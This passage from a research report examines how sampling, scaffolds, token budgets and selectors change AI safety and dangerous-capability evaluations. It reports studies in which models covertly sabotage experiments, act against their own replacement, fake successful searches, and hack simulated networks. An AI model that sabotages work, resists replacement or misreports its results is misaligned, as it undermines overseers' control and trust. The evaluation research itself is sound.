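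The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama's by 18.8. The multi-agent scaffold hardly changed the overall average, but on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions may be partly responsible. In a separate test, Gringras varied how forcefully a prompt told the models to look for bias. The most forceful version lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral).

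Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. He acknowledges that Opus, one of the models tested, was also the main model used to build the test software. Without Opus, the average fall under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3. The study did not test for scheming or dangerous knowledge, so scaffolds might have larger or smaller effects on those results.

### Customers the developer does not know

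A developer that lets other companies build on its model through an API cannot know what each customer will build. One customer might take a majority vote over twenty answers, and another might use a reranker trained on sales figures. Three temperatures, four numbers of attempts and five selectors make 60 combinations, and filters would add more. The developer also cannot test one scaffold and apply the same correction to every model, because map-reduce moved the results for Opus and Llama in opposite directions.

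One reply is that a developer could test a few representative configurations, such as single answers without filters, its own product with the default settings, and a best-of-n system with a common type of selector. OpenAI already does part of this. It runs its main tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, to check that the model itself meets the company's standard, but it tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour towards under-18s with the protections for that age group switched on. It also evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

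Testing a few configurations cannot represent every customer's system, but it can show whether a model's behaviour depends on the software around it. If it does, the developer can warn customers to test their own systems before relying on the published results.

Another reply is to give some of the testing to deployers, the companies that build products on the model. Gringras recommends testing the architectures that both developers and deployers intend to use. Deployers know their selector, filters and customers, while developers have specialist tests and can provide versions of a model that refuse less often, as OpenAI did for government testers of GPT-5.5. A sensible division of the work would have the developer test for dangerous capabilities and publish how often single answers show harmful behaviour, with the prompts and temperature it used. The deployer would then run the finished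 product on similar requests and compare the rates.

This division has gaps because a small company may not have the money or skill to test properly, and a customer who wants to misuse the model will not report the results. The developer still has to estimate what someone determined to misuse the model could do, even if every honest deployer tests its own product. If the developer releases the weights, it may not know who the deployers are.

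### Products that change after the test

A product can also change soon after its test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router chose which of several models would answer each message. OpenAI continuously trained this router on data such as which responses users preferred and when they switched models. Although the router selects models rather than answers, a reranker that learns from users' ratings could likewise make different choices a month after the test.

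Developers can also build new products on the same model. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September added an appendix about dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works continuously has many more chances to do something harmful than a chatbot that answers one question, so the original results did not necessarily apply to dots.

The usual reply is to test again when the system changes. The context in which people will use a model may also change, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluations to match that context. Developers would have to decide in advance which changes require a new test. Obvious candidates would be a new selector, a different number of attempts or the removal of a filter. For a router or reranker that changes constantly, tests at fixed intervals make more sense.

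Replaying past conversations could make repeat tests more realistic. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the answers automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own past conversations, the simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The method uses requests like those people make, but it forecasts how the model would behave without the product's other safeguards. To test a whole product, OpenAI would also have to run the conversations through its selector and filters.

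Repeating tests can be expensive for modes that make many attempts. Mahajan and a co-author accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary model. A developer could save money by running a few hundred fixed questions after each minor change and repeating the full evaluation only after a major one, but the short test would miss small changes in results. Gringras calculates that 500 questions per set-up give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe answers from 90% to about 84%.

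## The view that propensity should be measured without selection

When a product's selector changes, users may see more or fewer deceptive answers even though the model has not changed. A tester who wants to know whether the model itself has become more deceptive needs to measure it without the selector. On this view, the tester should sample answers under stated conditions and report the share of all answers that show the behaviour.

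Nobody seems to have published this as a complete argument against best-of-n testing. Parts of it appear in the literature on scheming, and the rest follows from arithmetic.

### What a tendency is

The argument starts by defining propensity as what a model tends to try to do, whether or not it can. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that one AI system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the right commands, while another might be able to prevent it when told to but never do so otherwise.

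*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, counts only voluntary scheming as evidence of propensity. Google DeepMind researchers said in comments on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a 2026 post, that they wanted to know how likely Gemini was to misbehave while they were doing their best to get useful work out of it. They estimate the possible harm from deliberate misuse separately, by measuring capabilities.

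An any-of-n rate is closer to a capability measure, which Redwood Research defines as an upper bound on a measure of risk. The chance that at least one of a hundred answers is deceptive can't be lower than the chance that a single answer is.

Testers who reject selection can still use difficult situations. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al.) put models under pressures such as scarce resources and found that they often chose high-risk tools. But a rate measured this way applies only to the situations tested. In one Google DeepMind scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%.

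### Why the worst answer can mislead

If a model deceives users in 1% of its answers, the worst of a hundred answers will be deceptive about 63% of the time. That figure describes the tail of the model's output, and a user who asks once has only a 1% chance of getting a deceptive answer.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues warn that hand-picked transcripts can likewise give a false impression of a model's propensity. They want researchers who publish such examples to also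 report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, makes a similar point in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* He objects to researchers who try a prompt, get a bad result and announce a discovery. For safety, he says, the right question is "how likely is it, and under what conditions this becomes more likely".

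These critics object to how researchers choose examples, and they do not discuss best-of-n sampling. A test that states its n and its selection rule is more transparent than a hand-picked transcript, but it still doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

Another objection is that any-of-n rates stop separating models as n grows. This has no obvious advocate in the literature, but it follows from the formula for repeated attempts. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every request in a test, and model B does so 5% of the time:

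| Answers per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

With one answer per request, B looks five times as bad as A. With a thousand, they look the same. (In a real test, the rate may level off below 100% because a model is practically certain to answer some requests safely.)

For very rare behaviour, however, a large n can reveal a difference between models. If one model shows the behaviour in one in 10,000 answers and another in one in a million, a few hundred answers from each will probably contain no instances. In 10,000 answers, the chance of at least one instance is 63% for the first model and 1% for the second. A tester who has drawn that many answers can also report the per-sample rates, so this is a reason to draw more answers, but not necessarily to report only the worst answer.

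### Who chooses n

A developer could truthfully report a harm rate of 1% for model A by choosing an n of 1, while a critic could truthfully report 63% by choosing an n of 100. No named researcher appears to have made this complaint about n, but *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem.

The researchers built simulated workplaces in which a model could, for instance, suppress a message recommending that its company stop using it. The first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to "circular analysis". Suppose a tester keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of that fall would probably have occurred anyway, because the tester had picked a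 version that happened to score high. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the model was trying to preserve itself.

To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen versions of each scenario. They then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They focused on how much each change in the situation multiplied the odds of misbehaviour, rather than on absolute rates. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%. They caution that the results may not carry over to more natural settings, because they designed the scenarios to produce misbehaviour.

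A similar bias arises when testers use the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a tester draws answers until one is harmful, then reports the rate as one divided by the number of answers drawn. If the true rate is 1%, such reports will average about 4.7%, because a few early hits give very high figures. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of answers in advance or by using a method that accounts for flexible stopping. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one such method, which continues testing until the estimated chance of a new kind of failure is low enough.

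Agreeing on n would solve much of the problem for any-of-n rates too, since the developer and the critic could no longer choose different values. A single-answer rate also depends on testers' choices of prompts and temperature. The complaint about n is therefore a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one against including selection.

### How many harmful answers to expect

The average per-sample rate is enough to predict the volume of harmful output:

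**expected harmful answers = number of uses × average rate**

This holds even if some requests are far riskier than others. In the earlier example of a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is one harmful answer on average, with a 63% chance of at least one and a 26% chance of more than one.

When the risk differs between requests, the average no longer settles the chance of at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula, in which each request has its own rate:

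**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

For a given average risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer is lowest when the risk is spread evenly across requests. If one of the million requests always produces a harmful answer and the others never do, the expected number of harmful answers is still one, but the chance of at least one is 100%.

The same arithmetic makes a count of incidents a poor measure of propensity. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected 698 incidents that people reported online between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319. Models might have become more inclined to scheme, but people might also have used agents more or reported incidents more often.

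Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well unselected answers predict the rates of misbehaviour that users later encounter. They compared the OpenAI method, which replays past conversations with a new model, with a test built from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the other test.

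The replays were less accurate at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The experiment is only indirect evidence against selecting answers, because it compared two ways of choosing prompts.

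### Many samples without selection

Testers who reject selection still need many answers from each model to estimate a rate precisely, but they count all of them instead of keeping one.

Anthropic has built separate tools for finding misbehaviour and for measuring it. Petri searches a wide range of situations for worrying examples. Bloom generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and reports the share of runs in which that behaviour is clearly present. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used 100 runs for each model and behaviour and repeated the whole set three times. When it ran individual scenarios five times each, the results varied most in those with middling average scores, where small differences in the conversation could change the outcome.

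Even a long run of harmless answers leaves some doubt. Suppose a tester draws n independent answers and none is deceptive. The usual 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which a clean result like this would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − U)^n = 0.05**

Unless n is small, U is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean answers, the upper bound is about 1%. A true rate of 1% would mean 10,000 deceptive answers in a million uses, so this result should not much reassure the developer of a popular product.

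Doctors face the same problem with surgical complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical paper that recommends reporting an upper bound on their probability. Low bounds need a lot of data. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials without an error. A bound of one in a million would take about three million trials.

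Published tests of misbehaviour are often much smaller. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 12 models 20 times each in a scenario where an AI agent disagreed with an experiment at its company. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 took a covert action in one, and the other ten models took none. For each of those ten, the exact upper bound on the rate of covert action is about 14%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank models. They found the scenario by searching for failures, mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model might only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to make it misbehave.

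Even when some failures occur, the estimate may still be rough. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports eight failures in 100,000 runs of one model. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 3 to 16 per 100,000. The trials also have to match the claim, because 300 answers to one question bound the failure rate for that question but provide little evidence about other questions.

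### Rare behaviour that still matters

The most direct reply to this view is that people who retry can get answers a model rarely gives. Jones and colleagues found that a model will give useful instructions for some requests it usually refuses if someone samples enough answers. An average rate of 1% does not show how much a persistent user could get. If every request has a 1% rate, a hundred attempts at each will produce at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests. If a tenth of the requests have a 10% rate and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at each will produce a harmful answer for only about 10% of requests. Testers who want to cover retries therefore need a rate for each request, although they still don't need a selector.

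Long-running agents raise a similar problem even when no one retries a task. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as editing a file or sending a network request. If each of 300 calls independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing damage, about 3% of runs will include some damage. A tester who reported only the rate per call would make the agent look very safe. The solution is to report the share of runs that include damage, using test runs as long as real ones.

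Averages can also hide a single catastrophic act. Jones and colleagues stress that one failure may be enough when the stakes are high, and that popular models answer billions of queries a day. If one query in ten million led to a failure, a billion queries would produce about 100 failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that rare. The chance of seeing it even once is less than 10%.

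Selection would not help here, because a selector can only pick the worst answer that the model has produced. Testers would need either far more answers or situations that make the failure more likely. Lynch, who also led Anthropic's 2025 study of AI blackmail, told Transformer about the second approach. When a model found a harmless way out of the scenario, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers added a line to rule it out. Such a stress test can show that a failure is possible, but the failure rate applies to an unusual situation.

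Summerfield and colleagues argue against accepting weaker evidence when the possible consequences are terrible, since that could encourage groupthink and confirmation bias. A regulator can accept this and still be cautious by asking for an unbiased estimate of how often the behaviour occurs and deciding that even a low rate is too high if the harm is serious enough. Testers also need to read the transcripts. *scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that a single number for scheming is unsafe to report on its own, because some errors come to light only when a person reads what the model did.

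### Misbehaviour that someone wants

Lynch and colleagues distinguish harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it acts against the user's instructions. Repeated attempts affect these two behaviors quite differently.

In one fictional scenario, Marcus, the founder of a failing company, wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a spreadsheet but refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. A real Marcus could open a new conversation and ask again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give him a 64% chance of getting the false minutes. He would know what he was looking for and discard every refusal, so an any-of-20 rate would fairly measure what he could obtain.

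Maya leads the project in the sabotage scenario. She had approved a training run, and Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the run would have no real effect. If Maya ran the job 20 times, she would reject any sabotage she noticed rather than search the results for the best example of it. Using an any-of-20 rate would mean treating her as though she shared Gemini's aim.

The answer Maya ends up with depends on what she favours, as it does with a product's selector. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are deceptive and she picks one of every ten. If the deceptive answers look better than the honest ones, perhaps because they falsely report success, she could pick one whenever it appears, and 18% of the answers she picks would be deceptive. Any-of-n testing is therefore harder to justify for deception that nobody wants, unless the selector favours it.

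Agents are a partial exception, because their actions can have effects before anyone chooses between them. If ten agents work on separate copies of a project and Maya keeps one, she discards any sabotage in the other nine. If all ten can edit the company's live database, she can't undo a deletion by choosing a different agent's report. In that case, the chance that at least one agent causes damage matters, even though nobody wanted any damage.

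Users can also select a false answer without meaning to. Suppose Ana owes her friends €84 and has no wish to cheat them, but she dislikes the chatbot's first answer and keeps asking until it tells her €71. If it gives that answer 10% of the time, she has a 65% chance of getting it within ten attempts.

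## How much extra attempts raise measured dangerous capability

Giving a model one short attempt at each task saves money, but early research suggested that extra attempts could greatly change the results of capability evaluations. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as they sampled more.

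Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems. With a simple scaffold and no best-of-n sampling, the model solved about 33% of them. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. This gap does not isolate the effect of extra attempts, because the top scaffolds often also had more tools and prompts written for the benchmark. To measure the effect of extra computation alone, testers have to keep the scaffold the same and change only the compute budget.

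### Larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this in a study published in June 2026. They tested three generations of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all with the same simple scaffold. They used five benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and the hardest medical conversations from HealthBench.

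They also analysed earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, the only ones of the seven that directly test a dangerous capability. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to obtain hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network.

On the five main benchmarks, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it so the run could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if a judge found that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

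Each model attempted every task in five runs under each of two conditions. In one, it received no feedback beyond a message that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. This is oracle feedback, which comes from a source that already knows the right answer. Under both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

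The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the range of budgets that other testers usually allow and the largest budget in the study:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
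| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On the first two benchmarks, the spread between models is nearly as large as the average gain, so 12 points is a poor prediction of any particular model's gain. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a model that learned to solve one more of them every time would gain more than eight points.

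The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench were small because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, they were small because all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the study allowed them more than 600 times as many.

In its blog post on the research, AISI gives much larger figures for software engineering because it starts from a lower budget. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two accounts are compatible, since a tester would miss a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but very little by stopping at the largest usual budget.

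The post also gives a rise of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. This is probably a relative increase, since the paper's gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were only about 12 percentage points over token ranges at least as wide.

All these results come from one simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues describe them as a lower bound on what extra computation can achieve. A better scaffold might use the same tokens more effectively. On the harder GAIA questions, the most capable Anthropic model Starace tested gained the most from structured scaffolds, although he had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models.

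### One long run or ten short ones

Larger budgets can pay for longer runs or for more of them. The opening section described how McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that were each a tenth as long. The results for all five benchmarks, averaged across the six models, were:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Difference | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
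|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | +0.283 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | +0.189 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | +0.063 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | +0.028 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | +0.028 | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks made up of questions answered without tools. A model can reach an answer to such a question fairly quickly, and starting again lets it try a different approach. The other three benchmarks require many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors, so a run with a tenth of the budget may end before the model has finished.

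The HealthBench figure is probably too high because the judge overrates some answers. It usually scores answers between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.38 as a success for this comparison. When they checked the judge against two stronger models, they found that it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high, so an answer that deserves 0.2 could pass. If a model submitted ten such answers and the errors were independent, the chance that the judge would overrate at least one by that much would be 84%.

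A task here counts as solved if any answer passes, so one overrated answer is enough, however many others the judge underrates. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because the judge underrates answers about as often as it overrates them, but that applies to an average score. They also found that the errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which would make the inflation smaller than this calculation suggests. Humanity's Last Exam does not have the same problem, because its judge accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, though it rejected 12% of the correct ones.

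On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. Only GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on FrontierMath, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. Six models provide only weak evidence of a trend, but there is a plausible explanation. The researchers found that newer models solve more tasks and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, solve them more reliably, and a model that nearly always succeeds at a task the first time has little to gain from starting again.

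These losses occur because the comparison keeps the total cost fixed, so each of the ten runs has to be short. If a misuser can afford ten full-length runs and needs only one success, ten runs can't be worse than one. Testers who want an upper bound should first make each run long enough, then repeat it. For short questions, they can spend most of the money on repeats.

The scores for ten short runs are a ceiling on what best-of-n sampling could achieve with the same runs, because a real selector would miss some correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a fairly good selector could lose several points and still leave ten runs ahead of one. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where the advantage is less than three points, a few wrong choices would erase it. (The score for the single long run is generous as well, because it counts any correct answer the model submitted along the way.)

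### Hacking tasks

The comparison between long and short runs did not include the hacking tasks, but AISI has studied how longer runs affect results on them. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments from early 2026 with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

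At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 per model, which a government institute or a large developer could afford.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points from a 25-fold increase in tokens. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

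In the later study, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. For most of these models, even the highest score is therefore only a lower bound on capability.

One reason for the steady rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent used to solve a task increased with the time a skilled person would need. An agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. There was a lot of variation around this trend, but it means that a fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and those may include the most dangerous ones.

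The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, despite using more than three times as many tokens as one attempt of 30 million.

Repeating attempts helps a great deal once each attempt is long enough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. Applying the pass@k estimator to GPT-5.5's results gives a 71% chance of at least one success in three attempts and 92% in five. A tester who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing GPT-5.5 fail.

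A person trying to break into a network also has to decide when to abandon an attempt and start another. Irregular proposed a measure that can help with this, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then

**cost per success = c / p**

Suppose attempts cost an average of $1 with a low token limit and succeed 1% of the time. With a medium limit they cost $4 and succeed 10% of the time, and with a high limit they cost $10 and succeed 15% of the time. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and $67. The cheapest strategy is to stop each attempt at the medium limit and start again, which would take ten attempts on average to succeed. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks, where the cost per success fell at first as the limit rose, then increased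 because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

Cheaper models allow far more attempts for the same money. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that one attempt of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cost of one Opus attempt would therefore cover 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 51%. But if the task were beyond the cheaper model's ability, all 71 would fail.

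### How budgets change time horizons

The token budget also affects the estimated time horizon, which AISI measures at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from roughly two hours to 14 hours for frontier models.

Progress also looks faster with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the time horizon doubled every five months at the lower budget, it would double roughly every three months at the higher one.

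The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long people need for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time with just 2.5 million tokens, so testers can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model failed.

AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million in its regular tracking because success rates without a limit would be too high to calculate a time horizon, and because a fixed limit lets it compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. A score used to measure progress therefore should not also be used as an upper bound on risk. AISI now recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets.

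### What the newest models gain

By late 2026, the best models were scoring at or near the maximum on some of these benchmarks. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, so the gains that AISI measured on FrontierMath may already be out of date. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, which leaves no room for further attempts to raise its score.

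Models still have room to improve on harder tests. On a version of ExploitBench from June to August 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

SRE-Bench provides a more direct measurement of repeated attempts. It tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing the source code, a skill that is useful for finding security flaws. OpenAI gives these results:

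| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Three more attempts raised Sol's score by 12.8 points and Astra's by 11.2. With those attempts, Sol solved 29% of the tasks it had failed at first, and Astra solved 93%. Most of Astra's first failures were therefore due to chance, while most of Sol's were on tasks it could rarely or never do.

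Sol solved far fewer tasks within four attempts than its 55.9% average would suggest, because the tasks differ in difficulty. If it had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task and its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% of them. To find out whether a failure reflects bad luck or a lack of ability, testers need several attempts at each task rather than one attempt at more tasks.

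Repeated attempts could add almost nothing to the measured success rate on AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12 of its own. The 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78%, and at that rate at least one of two attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

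GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A mistake in the set-up also gave all three models more initial access to the network than AISI intended.

Press coverage of the test shows how easily readers can mistake a best-of-n result for a typical one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline time from the fastest of the 12 runs, which cost about $50. According to the same article, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

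An attacker could get a result that fast by running 12 copies at once and stopping the rest when the first succeeded. But running all 12 would cost around $600 if the copies used tokens at similar rates. So extra attempts can save time even when a model always succeeds, though they don't necessarily save money.

### Whether a user could find the attempt that worked

All these scores depend on the tester knowing which attempts succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps the model itself by comparing runs with and without oracle feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first answer in a run and the last one that added anything:

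| Benchmark | With oracle feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The benefit of feedback was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models got about 24% of questions right with their first answer. The success rate eventually reached about 50% with feedback and 33% without it.

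Feedback helps partly because a model that learns its answer is wrong can keep looking. Without feedback, a model that had settled on a wrong answer had no particular reason to abandon it, and 98% of such runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating itself. Feedback also makes guessing possible, so the researchers excluded multiple-choice questions, where a model could have tried each option until it learned that one was right.

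Even the 9.3-point gain without feedback is more than an ordinary user would get, because it counts a run as successful if any answer in it was correct. A user who did not know the answer would have to choose among several different ones. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

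A small pilot by the same researchers suggested that using a language model to select answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. That could help developers of best-of-n products, but it also means that a misuser who can't judge the answers could get some help from another model.

Hacking comes close to the conditions of the oracle tests because an attacker can run an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) and see whether it gains access. McFadyen and colleagues regard oracle feedback as most realistic for tasks like this, where running a program or checking a proof gives a clear result. It is less realistic for open-ended questions that call for expert judgement.

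However, testing an exploit on a real target can alert its defenders, and AISI's simulated networks had no security staff watching for intruders. If a company would notice the third failed attempt and shut the attacker out, pass@3 would measure the danger better than pass@100. An attacker can sometimes avoid detection by practising on a private copy of the same software.

A biological protocol (a written laboratory procedure) is much harder to check because each test needs materials, equipment and possibly weeks of work. A test might fail because of a mistake in the protocol or poor technique, so a novice could discard the one correct version.

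AISI suggests that extra computation may help less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, as it can be for biological protocols. Neither of AISI's studies tested such protocols, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A user might have an imperfect verifier, such as a knowledgeable friend or another model. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a difficult task, each with a 1% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, one attempt is correct and 99 are wrong, so the verifier accepts 0.9 correct answers and 4.95 wrong ones. This leaves the user with about six candidates, of which about 15% (0.9 / 5.85) are correct.

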